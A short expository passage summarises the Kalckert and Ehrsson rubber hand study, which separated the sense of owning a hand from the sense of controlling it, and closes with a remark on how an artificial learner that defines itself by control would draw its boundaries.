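*Moving a Rubber Hand That Feels Like Your Own* (Kalckert and Ehrsson, 2012) separated the sense of owning a hand from the sense of controlling it. Each participant's hidden finger was linked to the finger of a model hand so they moved together. When participants moved their own finger, they tended to feel both ownership and control. When the experimenter moved it, the sense of control disappeared but ownership remained. When the model hand faced the wrong way, participants could still feel that they controlled it, but not that it was theirs. An artificial learner that defined itself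 only by what it controlled would include the backwards hand and exclude the hand moved by the experimenter.
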